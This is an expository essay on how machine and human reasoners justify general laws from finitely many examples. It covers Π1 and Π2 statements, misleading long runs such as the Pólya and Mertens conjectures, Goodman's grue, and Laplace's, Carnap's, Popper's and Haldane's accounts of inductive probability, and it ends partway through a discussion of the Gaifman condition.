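# How machines learn general laws from finitely many examples

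## Why do finitely many examples not settle a general law?

Inductive generalisation is the step from particular cases to a claim about all cases. A chemist melts some samples of copper and states a melting point for all copper. Machines take the same step when, for example, a spam filter trained on a few thousand labelled messages sorts messages written after its training ended. The general claim covers more cases than the reasoner has seen, often infinitely more, and philosophers have long asked what could justify it. Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the second or third century, held that outside formal settings, where a universal statement can be true by definition, the only justification would be to examine every instance. Terwijn (2005) notes in *Probabilistic Logic and Induction* that this is impossible in most cases.

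### Instances and counterexamples

A universal statement, or law, is a claim that something holds for every object in a domain. Logicians write it ∀x φ(x), where ∀, the universal quantifier, means "for every" and φ(x) is a condition that an object x may or may not meet. An instance is the same claim about one named object. For example, if φ(x) is the condition "x is the sum of two prime numbers", then the instance φ(8) is true because 8 = 3 + 5. A counterexample is an object that does not meet the condition.

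A general law implies all its instances, so one false instance refutes it, but finitely many true instances do not generally prove it. Suppose we check a condition for the numbers 1 to n and it holds each time. The condition "x is at most n" passes the same checks but fails at n + 1. So no argument from "it holds for 1 to n" to "it holds for every number" is valid by its form alone, however large n is. A complete list of checked cases does entail the law, but such a list is possible only when the domain is finite.

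Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the asymmetry that observation can refute a theory but never verify it. The reverse is true of existence claims, because a single example proves "there is an x such that φ(x)", but no number of failed searches through an infinite domain disproves it.

Random sampling offers a weaker guarantee. Terwijn reads "for every x" as "for all but a fraction ε of the x's", where the fraction is measured by the chance that a random draw turns up an exception. If that chance is at least ε, then m independent draws miss every exception with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 1%, 300 draws would all miss less than 5% of the time, so 300 draws without an exception are fair evidence that exceptions are rarer than 1%, but no evidence that there are none. The calculation also assumes that the cases are drawn at random from the same source as later ones. Checking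 the numbers in order from 1 upwards is not random sampling, and infinitely many numbers lie beyond any range that a computer can cover.

### Laws that a search can refute, and laws that it cannot

Statements about whole numbers make good test cases because the observations contain no measurement error. Logicians call a statement a Π1 sentence if it has the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a computation can check each φ(n). One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check any given even number because there are only finitely many pairs to try. If the conjecture is false, a computer that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually find a counterexample and stop. If it is true, the computer will run forever, and its output will always look the same as that of a search that has not yet reached its counterexample.

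Single cases neither verify nor refute a Π2 sentence, which has the form "for every n there is an m such that φ(n, m)", where a computation can check each φ(n, m). An example is "there are infinitely many twin primes", meaning pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It claims that for every n there is a larger m such that m and m + 2 are both prime. For n = 1000, a short search finds 1019 and 1021. If a search for some enormous n has run for a year and found nothing, the next pair may still lie further on. Establishing that n is a counterexample requires showing that no pair lies above it, and that is itself a Π1 sentence, which no amount of checking can verify.

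The distinction matters for software as well as for primes. "This program never overwrites a protected file" is a Π1 sentence if we can replay each run step by step, and one run that overwrites such a file refutes it. "This program eventually stops on every input" is Π2, and a tester who waits an hour without getting an answer has not refuted it, because the program may still stop later.

Mathematicians have proved weaker versions of the twin prime conjecture, which are also Π2 sentences. Yitang Zhang showed in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 70 million apart. A collaboration that included Terence Tao cut the figure to 246 a year later, and on 4 September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su announced 186, which he reached with an internal version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Su said the conjecture itself was still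 far out of reach. A structural obstacle keeps the sieve methods behind these results from reaching a gap of 2, and finer calculation will not remove it.

### Long runs that misled

Even a law that has held through a very long check can be false. Number theory has some well-known examples.

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In terms of the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, the conjecture is that the sum λ(1) + … + λ(n) is zero or negative. Brian Haselgrove proved it false in 1958 without producing a counterexample. The smallest counterexample, which Minoru Tanaka identified in 1980, is n = 906,150,257, so anyone checking in order would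 find more than 906 million confirming cases first.

The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, is a more extreme case. It concerns the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is divisible by a square larger than 1, and otherwise +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) over all n up to x. The conjecture was that M(x) lies strictly between −√x and √x for every x greater than 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, later computed M(x) for every whole number x up to 10^16 and found no counterexample.

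Nobody has computed a value of M(x) that breaks the bound. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, showed that the first violation lies below about exp(1.96 × 10^19), a number with some 8.5 × 10^18 digits. The upper limit that followed from the 1985 data was exp(3.21 × 10^64). A July 2026 version of *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (Johnston and Trudgian, 2025) still reported that the bound had been checked up to 10^16 and gave Kim and Nguyen's figure as the upper limit.

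The disproof also explains why checking was so uninformative. If the conjecture were true, one could write M(x)/√x, up to a vanishing error, as a sum of infinitely many waves in the logarithm of x, each with its own frequency and height. The heights add up to infinity, so the total can pass 1 wherever enough waves peak together. Such coincidences are rare, and Odlyzko and te Riele needed an algorithm for finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices to locate one. A formula that Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune fitted to numerical data puts the peaks of |M(x)|/√x at roughly half the square root of log log log x, which is about 0.57 at x = 10^16 and reaches 1 only near exp(5.15 × 10^23). Kim and Nguyen doubt the formula because they found a violation far below that point. Even so, it suggests how slowly the peaks may grow. A check up to 10^16 would have found no counterexample whether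 the conjecture was true or false.

A slightly weaker law, which allows M(x) to grow as fast as a constant times x^(1/2 + ε) for any ε above zero, fits the same values. It is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's AI system Claude in November 2026, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Only the weaker law is true, but the data up to 10^16 could not have shown this because they fit both laws.

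### Where Goldbach's conjecture stands

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, remains unproved. In 2014, Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published a check of every even number up to 4·10^18. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) counts 2·10^18 − 1 confirming instances and no counterexample.

In September 2026 a GPT-6 Astra user who goes by Captain Sude announced a proof of a law weaker than Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two positive whole numbers whose λ value is −1. Primes have that value, but so do 8 and 12, so the law follows from Goldbach's conjecture and does not imply it. Alexander Mangerel's 2024 result covered only sufficiently large even numbers and assumed a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof is by contradiction. If some even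 number had no such sum, a function built from λ would respect multiplication throughout a finite number system, and every square in that system would then have the value +1. But some prime is a square there, and its value is −1. The proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on the result, states that the original conjecture is still open.

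The case for Goldbach's conjecture thus still rests on instances. The number 8 is the sum of two primes in one way, 50 in four ways and 100 in six, and the count tends to rise as the numbers grow. If the primes behave roughly like a random scatter of the right density, a counterexample would most likely have turned up among small numbers, which people have checked. For the Mertens conjecture, a counterexample was more likely among large numbers, beyond the range checked. The expected scarcity of large counterexamples is a reason for confidence in Goldbach beyond the number of confirmations, though it depends on an assumption about primes that nobody has proved in the form required.

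### The same examples fit incompatible laws

A learner usually has to choose a law as well as judge whether it holds, and examples give even less guidance for that choice. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two laws imply different colours for any emerald first examined on or after that date.

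Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we take as basic. If "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, then a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Logic alone does not favour either vocabulary, so Goodman preferred the predicates that people had used successfully in past predictions. This criterion may seem unsatisfying, but in adopting it he conceded that the preference for "green" comes from something other than the emeralds.

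The same examples can fit rules that disagree about new cases. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits both 2n and 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), but the next term is 10 under the first rule and 34 under the second. The same problem arises for a learner that labels objects "yes" or "no" using three yes-or-no features, which allow eight kinds of object. If the learner has seen the correct labels for five kinds, 2^3 = 8 rules agree with everything it has seen, and for each unseen kind four of those rules give "yes" and four give "no". A learner that required only consistency with its examples would have no grounds for predicting the unseen labels. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew this conclusion for machine learning in 1980. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the same examples, and every learner that generalises has one, whether or not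 its designers chose it.

Probability theory makes it possible to state exactly what the examples contribute. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

In Bayes' rule, P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. When H is a law and E is a set of its instances, P(E | H) is 1, so the rule reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E). Confirming cases therefore raise a law's probability only to the extent that they were unexpected. The lack of counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture up to 10^16 was to be expected even if the conjecture was false, so P(E) was close to 1 and the evidence barely raised the conjecture's probability. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail the observations of emeralds so far, so those observations raise both probabilities by the same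 factor and leave their ratio unchanged from the prior.

Machine reasoners get from finitely many examples to a general law in three ways. One is to start from a prior that gives laws nonzero probability, which confirming cases can then raise. The Gaifman condition specifies how a law's probability should relate to the probabilities of its instances. Another is to restrict the hypothesis space, the set of rules the learner can consider, so that a modest number of examples rules out all but one rule or a few similar ones. Such a learner can go badly wrong if the true rule was never in the space. The third is proof, which covers every case but requires an exactly stated law and axioms to derive it from. These are available in number theory but not in spam filtering, where the learner has only example messages.

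## Can observed cases make a law probable at all?

Bayes' rule multiplies a law's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a law with a prior of zero stays at zero however many confirming cases are observed. One of the oldest probabilistic accounts of induction gives laws a prior of zero, though this may not be a defect.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the account in 1774. Suppose that each case independently satisfies some condition with the same unknown probability θ. Knowing nothing about θ, Laplace treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a uniform prior. For a given θ, the chance that n cases all succeed is θ^n. Averaging over the prior gives

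P(n successes in a row) = ∫₀¹ θ^n dθ = 1/(n + 1).

To find the chance that the next case succeeds too, we divide the probability of n + 1 successes by the probability of n:

[1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the resulting figures as 1,826,213 past sunrises and a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215 that the sun will rise tomorrow.

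The same division gives the chance that the next k cases all succeed, which is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). For any fixed n, this tends to zero as k grows. On Laplace's figures, the chance of another 5,000 years of unbroken sunrises is about 1/2. A law entails every such run of successes, so it cannot be more probable than any of them. Its probability is therefore zero both before and after the observations.

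A law about a finite population can also be improbable under the rule. If 100 cases have all succeeded and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1000 to 101 against all the rest succeeding. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who worked out this example in 1847, thought the result was contrary to everyone's notions but correctly derived. He explained that the rule assumes we know nothing except the run of cases. We usually know more, for instance that nature tends to follow uniform laws, so he regarded the rule's probabilities as minimum values.

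### Carnap's answer: confirm the next case

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), tried to derive probabilities from the structure of a language. A state description specifies which properties every object has. Giving all state descriptions equal weight, though seemingly neutral, makes learning impossible. Take 101 objects and one property, and suppose the first 100 objects have it. Two state descriptions remain, one in which the last object has the property and one in which it doesn't, so the probability that it has the property is 1/2. The probability would also be 1/2 if none of the first 100 had the property.

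Carnap instead gave equal weight to each structure description, which records only how many objects have each combination of properties. He then divided each structure description's weight equally among the state descriptions that match it. With one property, this reproduces Laplace's rule. After s confirming cases, a law about N objects has probability (s + 1)/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows.

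Carnap accepted that laws could have probability zero because he thought that people who call a law reliable are making a claim about particular cases. An engineer who trusts the laws of mechanics is betting that this bridge will stand, and perhaps the other bridges that engineers will build, but not that the laws hold at every point in space and time. Carnap therefore measured a law's reliability by its instance confirmation, the probability that one new object will obey it. This value does not depend on the size of the universe, and it can be higher for one law than for its rival even when both laws have probability zero. Prediction also does not require a law as an intermediate step. Someone who has seen many white swans can bet on the colour of the next one without any view about all swans.

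This account works well for decisions that involve a few more cases, but less well when a system will face as many new cases as it has seen. After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next 1,000 cases all succeed is again about 1/2, and Carnap's own examples included every bridge built in the next thousand years. Instance confirmation also stays high for laws known to be false, because it measures how rare exceptions are likely to be, not whether any exist. With one exception in a million observed cases, it is about 0.999998.

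### Popper's argument that the zero is correct

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, argued that every law in an infinite universe has probability zero on any finite evidence, and that this does not harm science. "All planets move in circles" entails "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a special ellipse. The circle law therefore rules out more, which means that more observations could refute it and that it cannot be more probable than the ellipse law. A scientist who wanted only high probability would always choose the vaguer claim. Popper proposed judging theories by corroboration, which is how well they have stood up to severe tests. Corroboration is not a probability, and it can rise while the probability stays at zero.

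Popper's main argument that a law has probability zero assumes that instances are independent. He held that, before any evidence, learning that one object has property A should not change the probability that another has it. If each instance has probability p, the first n instances together have probability p^n, which tends to zero unless p = 1. Popper took the law's probability to be this limit, as the Gaifman condition requires. Setting p = 1 does not solve the problem, because the same reasoning would make "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" both certain, and both can be true only if there are no swans.

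Popper argued that rejecting independence means assuming, before any evidence, that the instances are connected. This is a factual assumption, and David Hume had already argued that experience cannot justify it without circularity. Popper was right that a prior which allows learning is not neutral.

But under independence, 100 successes leave the probability of the next one unchanged, just as they do under Carnap's equal weights for state descriptions. *Popper on Induction and Independence* (Langtry, 1977) also shows that independence contradicts Popper's other premises. Independence forces every universal statement to have probability 0 or 1. "Object k is not A" is logically equivalent to a universal statement, "whatever is identical to k is not A", so it too must have probability 0 or 1. Popper's premises exclude 1, so its probability is 0, and by symmetry the same is true for every other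 object. "Something is not A" then has probability 0, and so does "everything is A", although one of them must be true. A defender of Popper could block this proof by restricting independence to simple statements such as "k is A", but observed cases would still not change the probability of the next one.

The probability axioms don't require independence. The philosopher Colin Howson argued in 1973 that the logical probability of a law need not be zero, and *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, an obituary from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, says this removed an essential part of Popper's philosophy. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* reads Popper more narrowly, as arguing against equating probability with confirmation, which requires only that some laws have probability zero. That claim is easier to defend, and it allows other laws to have prior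 probabilities above zero.

### The repair by Wrinch, Jeffreys and Haldane

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that a law must have its own share of the prior probability. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a specific rule in 1932. The simplest version gives the law prior probability 1/2 and spreads the other half uniformly over θ, as in Laplace's calculation.

If the law is true, n successes are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule,

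P(law | n successes) = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2) · 1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The law's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two and 11/12 after ten. Laplace used the same expression for the probability that the next case succeeds, but here it is the probability that every case does.

After 10 successes, the next 11 cases could all succeed in two ways. Either the law is true (probability 11/12), or it is false (probability 1/12) and the run continues anyway. If the law is false, Laplace's probability that the run continues is 11/22 = 1/2. The total probability is 11/12 + (1/12 × 1/2) = 23/24.

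| Prediction after 10 successes | Laplace | Haldane |
|---|---|---|
| The next case succeeds | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 143/144 ≈ 0.993 |
| The next 11 cases all succeed | 1/2 | 23/24 ≈ 0.958 |
| The next 1,000 cases all succeed | 11/1011 ≈ 0.011 | ≈ 0.918 |
| Every future case succeeds | 0 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 |

The two rules make similar predictions about the next case but very different ones about long runs. The chance that the next case is an exception is 1/(n + 2)² under Haldane's rule and 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's. A single exception reduces the law's probability to zero, and after that the two rules make the same predictions.

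Jeffreys applied the idea to finite populations and assigned positive prior probability to both extremes, that all members have the property and that none do. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) links this step to his preparation for hypothesis testing, where a precise hypothesis also needs a prior probability above zero.

To confirm a law, we must assign the reserved half of the prior probability to the statement that every case succeeds. Assigning it to θ = 1 is not enough if θ is a long-run frequency because, as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out, a long-run frequency of 1 does not exclude exceptions. For example, the frequency of non-primes among the whole numbers tends to 1, yet infinitely many whole numbers are prime.

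### Hintikka's systems

Haldane's rule deals with a single law. In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built systems that spread prior probability over many laws, where each law specifies which kinds of object exist.

Earlier work had shown why laws got zero probability. W. E. Johnson in the 1920s, and later Carnap, assumed that the probability of seeing a given kind next depends only on the sample size and on how often that kind has appeared. With three or more kinds, this assumption (plus some weaker ones) either rules out learning or leads to a continuous prior that gives every law zero probability. Hintikka and his successors also let the probability depend on how many different kinds have appeared, so laws can start with a probability above zero.

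If swans can be white, black or grey, there are seven possible answers to the question of which colours occur: one colour alone (three ways), two colours (three ways) or all three. Each answer gets a prior of 1/7, with a uniform distribution over the proportions of its colours. After ten white swans, "all swans are white" has probability 66/79, or about 0.84. If the eleventh swan is black, the probability of that law drops to zero, but "all swans are white or black" now has probability 13/15, or about 0.87. Haldane's rule would leave only frequencies after the first exception, while this method can still make a weaker law probable.

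Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, kept Carnap's framework but introduced a rule that revises the inductive method itself as evidence comes in. Under this rule, an endless sequence of uniform cases has a probability above zero.

### Settling for "almost all"

Another option is to keep Laplace's prior and give up strict laws. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considered the hypothesis that θ is at least 1 − ε, meaning that exceptions make up at most a fraction ε of cases. After n successes its probability is

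1 − (1 − ε)^(n + 1).

With ε at 1% and 300 successes, this probability is about 95%, close to what random sampling gave for the same numbers without any prior. It tends to 1 as successes accumulate for every fixed ε above zero, but the probability of the strict law stays at zero.

A rule that holds in "almost all" cases is usually enough for a spam filter, but it may not be enough for a program that must never overwrite a protected file. An exception rate just under 1% still allows nearly 10,000 failures in a million runs. Hutter called settling for weaker hypotheses of this kind "not unreasonable" but unattractive, and preferred to give the universal law a positive prior probability.

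### Is the prior mass put in by hand?

The obvious complaint about Haldane's rule is that the law ends up probable because someone assigned it a high enough probability at the start, without any observation to support that assignment. Howson (2013), in *Hume's theorem*, sharpened this complaint by arguing that the probability calculus itself supports Hume's case against induction. This is consistent with his 1973 paper, because the axioms permit a positive prior for a law but give no reason to adopt one.

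Jeffreys replied that Laplace's prior is also a choice, and a worse one. The low probability it gives to long runs, he wrote, "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, similarly argue that a prior that assigns a law zero probability expresses certainty that the law is false rather than ignorance. They cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who read the uniform prior as the state of someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and therefore already has a counterexample to the law before the first observation.

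I would not follow Lee and Pawitan to their own solution, if only because of the primes.

Their measure, a form of statistical confidence, needs no prior and reaches 100% after one confirming case. For example, someone who used it and checked only the number 1, which is not prime, would be certain that no number is prime.

Wagenmakers and colleagues reply by varying the assumptions. If the prior odds on the law are d, the odds after n successes are d(n + 1). A law that starts with a probability of one in a thousand therefore needs 998 successes to reach 1/2, and enough successes will outweigh any prior above zero. The prior has a large effect in small samples, but this shrinks to very little as the sample grows. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, adds that disagreements about priors often come from differences in background information. A chemist who melts a few samples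 of copper already knows that other pure metals have fixed melting points, and can reasonably start with a prior well above one in a thousand.

These replies justify a positive prior for some laws but do not determine which ones. Infinitely many incompatible laws fit any finite set of observations, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ranking laws by simplicity and giving later laws lower priors, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Popper objected that such a ranking can favor a law over one that must be at least as probable. It would rank the circle law above the ellipse law, even though every circle is an ellipse. The conflict disappears if the ranking compares circles with non-circular ellipses, since neither law then entails the other. Solomonoff's prior extends the ranking to all computable hypotheses.

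The half of the prior assigned to the law being false needs as much care. Haldane's rule assumes that if a law is false, every exception rate is equally likely, so a long run without exceptions would be surprising. With 10^16 confirming cases, the rule gives the Mertens conjecture a probability of about 1 − 10^−16, even though the conjecture is false. Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version in which exceptions would be rare even if the law were false, at an average rate of 1/(α + 1). In that version, n confirming cases multiply the odds on the law by n/α + 1 instead of n + 1. With α at 10^16, the same cases only double the odds, and the conjecture's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

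## What does the Gaifman condition require, and what does it buy?

Under Haldane's rule, a law starts with a positive prior, and its probability climbs towards 1 as confirming cases accumulate. A positive prior alone does not guarantee this, because a reasoner can obey the axioms of probability, give a law a prior of 0.3, see every test succeed, and still never raise the law's probability above 0.6. The Gaifman condition rules this out by fixing how the probability of a law relates to the probabilities of its instances.

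### Probabilities on sentences

First-order logic is the standard formal language for stating laws. Its sentences are built from names for objects, predicates such as "x is black", the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). A model specifies which objects exist, what each name refers to and which objects each predicate applies to. Every sentence is therefore either true or false in a given model. A sentence is valid if it is true in every model, and consistent if it is true in at least one.

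A probability on sentences gives each sentence A a number P(A), never negative, and obeys two rules:

- Every valid sentence has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

The other familiar properties follow: P(¬A) is 1 − P(A), a sentence is never more probable than one it entails, and equivalent sentences have the same probability. We can picture P as weight spread over models, where P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proved that this picture is exact for any countable vocabulary, meaning one whose symbols we can number 1, 2, 3, and so on. The paper uses higher-order logic, which also quantifies over properties and functions, but the ideas carry over to the first-order case.

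The two rules leave some freedom in how to treat quantifiers. Let t₁, t₂, … be a list of all the names in the language. A law entails each of its instances, so P(∀x φ(x)) is at most P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)) for every n. The second number can only fall as n grows, so it approaches a limit, and the law's probability is at most that limit. The Gaifman condition requires the two to be equal:

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞.

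For existence claims it requires

P(∃x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) ∨ … ∨ φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞.

Each version implies the other, because "something is φ" is the negation of "everything is not φ". One name per object is enough. In arithmetic, "8", "3 + 5" and "2 × 4" all refer to the same number, so the list can run 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The logician Haim Gaifman introduced the condition in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir made it an axiom for reasoning about sequences of observations. Their language has a name for every whole number and "empirical" predicates such as "toss n lands heads".

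Under the Gaifman condition, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. A sentence without quantifiers then describes only finitely many tosses. The first n tosses all land heads with probability 2^−n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so "every toss lands heads" has probability 0. "After every toss there is a later toss that lands heads" is more complex, with the ∀∃ form of a Π2 sentence. After any given toss, at least one of the next m lands heads with probability 1 − 2^−m, which tends to 1 as m grows, so each instance of the sentence has probability 1. Any finite set of instances therefore also has probability 1, and by the condition so does the whole sentence.

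### What the condition assumes about names

A law can be false even though all its instances are true. *MPC Completeness*, a set of logic course notes, gives an example in which the domain is all human beings but every name in the language refers to an ancient Greek philosopher. Every instance of "everyone is Greek" is then true, but the law is false.

This cannot happen if every object has a name, because any counterexample then refutes a particular instance, so the law is true exactly when all its instances are. To derive the Gaifman condition from this, we also need countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events add up to the probability that one of them happens. It implies that, as n grows, the probability that the first n instances are all true tends to the probability that every instance is true.

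Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state that a fixed domain in which every object has a name entails the condition. But their proof relies on countable additivity, and the two rules for probabilities on sentences do not guarantee countable additivity once we exclude models with other domains. Suppose that every raven has a number, that exactly one raven is not black, and that a fair lottery over all the whole numbers picks which one. Each number has probability zero. For any n, the first n ravens are certain to be black, yet "all ravens are black" is certain to be false. The lottery satisfies both rules but violates the Gaifman condition. It also violates countable additivity, because the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to 0 instead of 1.

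If we allow all models, including those with unnamed objects, countable additivity needs no extra assumption. Hutter and colleagues derive it from the compactness theorem, by which a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset has one. The lottery then assigns the same probabilities to sentences as a reasoner who is certain that the exception is an unnamed raven.

A probability can violate the Gaifman condition only by putting weight on unnamed exceptions. Hutter and colleagues call a model separating if, whenever some object fits a description that the language can express, a named object fits it too. This is slightly weaker than requiring a name for every object, since a separating model may contain an unnamed object if every description it fits also fits some named object. They proved that, for a countable vocabulary, a probability satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it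 gives zero total weight to the models that are not separating.

### How far confirming cases can raise a law

Write Eₙ for "the first n instances are all true". Since the law entails Eₙ, Bayes' rule again reduces to

P(∀x φ | Eₙ) = P(∀x φ) / P(Eₙ).

The numerator is constant and the denominator falls towards a limit L. If the law's prior is zero, the ratio is zero for every n. If the prior is positive, the ratio tends to P(∀x φ)/L, which equals 1 only if L = P(∀x φ). So the law's probability tends to 1 exactly when its prior is positive and the Gaifman condition holds for φ.

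For an example of failure, suppose a reasoner spreads its belief about ravens as follows:

- 0.3 on the law that all ravens are black.
- 0.2 on the possibility that every named raven is black but some unnamed raven is not.
- 0.5 on the possibility that some named raven is not black. Half of this 0.5 is on the first exception being raven 1, a quarter on its being raven 2, an eighth on raven 3, and so on.

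After n black ravens, 0.5 × 2^−n of the last share remains, so

P(law | Eₙ) = 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^−n).

The law's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.4 after one black raven, 0.48 after two and 0.599 after ten, but it never reaches 0.6. The observations gradually remove the 0.5 probability initially assigned to named exceptions, but they cannot change the ratio of 0.3 to 0.2 between the law and an unnamed exception, because both predict the same observations.

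| Prior | P(law) | Limit of P(Eₙ) | Limit of P(law given Eₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haldane's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unnamed exception possible | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Laplace's rule satisfies the Gaifman condition but gives the law a prior of zero. The prior in the last row has the opposite fault, but it still predicts well. After ten black ravens, it gives a probability of about 0.9995 that the next named raven is black. Someone who cares only about the next case, as Carnap recommended, would have no reason to object.

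A reasoner that satisfies the condition can also stall if it never inspects some of the named objects. Suppose every raven has a number, and the 0.2 probability is assigned to exceptions that occur only among odd-numbered ravens. A reasoner that inspects only even-numbered ravens will also stall at 0.6, but inspecting the odd-numbered ones would settle the question.

### Confirming every law that could be true

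The derivation deals with one law at a time. A general-purpose reasoner would need a prior that can confirm any law that might turn out to be true, and so a prior that gives none of them zero. The nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. It follows that anything possible should have a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement, which differ in what they count as possible:

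- The strong Cournot condition gives a positive probability to every consistent sentence, that is, every sentence true in some model.
- The weak Cournot condition gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating model.

They proved that, for a countable vocabulary, a probability can confirm every law that is true in some separating model if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and the weak Cournot condition. A law is confirmed if its probability tends to 1 as its instances turn out true, one after another, through the whole list of names.

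The "if" part follows from the derivation. For the "only if" part, a probability that can confirm every such law must assign each one a positive prior. It must also assign a positive prior to every other sentence A that is true in a separating model, because A is equivalent to the law "for every x, A and x = x".

The Gaifman condition also holds for a law ∀x φ(x) that is false in every separating model. In any separating model, the law has a named counterexample, t. The weaker law "for every x, φ(x) or not φ(t)" is true in that model, so the reasoner can confirm it and the Gaifman condition holds for it. Its probability is P(∀x φ) + P(¬φ(t)), because the two parts cannot both be true. Once t appears in the list of names, the probability that its first n instances all hold is likewise P(Eₙ) + P(¬φ(t)). Subtracting P(¬φ(t)) from both gives the Gaifman condition for φ.

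Priors that meet both conditions exist. Hutter and colleagues list the sentences that have separating models, choose one such model for each, and give the model for the i-th sentence a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. Every sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its own model, and only separating models get any weight. This construction doesn't give a program for computing the prior, because no algorithm can decide which sentences belong on the list.

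Hutter and colleagues conclude that anyone constructing a prior has to consider quantified sentences from the beginning, even if the only aim is to predict the next raven. A prior chosen only for individual cases can go wrong about laws. In their example, the prior gives equal weight to every pattern of black and non-black ravens, a scheme that Carnap rejected because it prevents learning. This prior also makes the reasoner certain from the outset that a non-black raven exists, and no number of black ravens will change that.

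We also can't tell from the theorem how many instances a reasoner will need. In the construction above, a law in 1,000th place may start with a probability of about one in a million. It cannot reach 1/2 until the observations have eliminated nearly all the weight on its rivals, and some rivals may agree with it for the first 10^20 cases. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" can both have positive priors, and the theorem does not favour either before 2030.

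Gaifman and Snir proved a convergence result that covers every sentence in their language, including Π2 sentences. Suppose a reasoner learns the truth values of simple sentences, such as the outcomes of individual tosses, and these are enough to tell any two possible worlds apart. Then with probability 1 its belief in any sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. Here "with probability 1" means according to the reasoner's own prior. Laplace's prior meets the theorem's requirements, but it gives probability zero to the world in which every case succeeds, so a reasoner who used it would keep that law at zero forever even if the law were true. Gaifman and Snir therefore describe the result as an "inner justification" that does not justify any particular prior.

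### Why not give every consistent sentence a positive probability?

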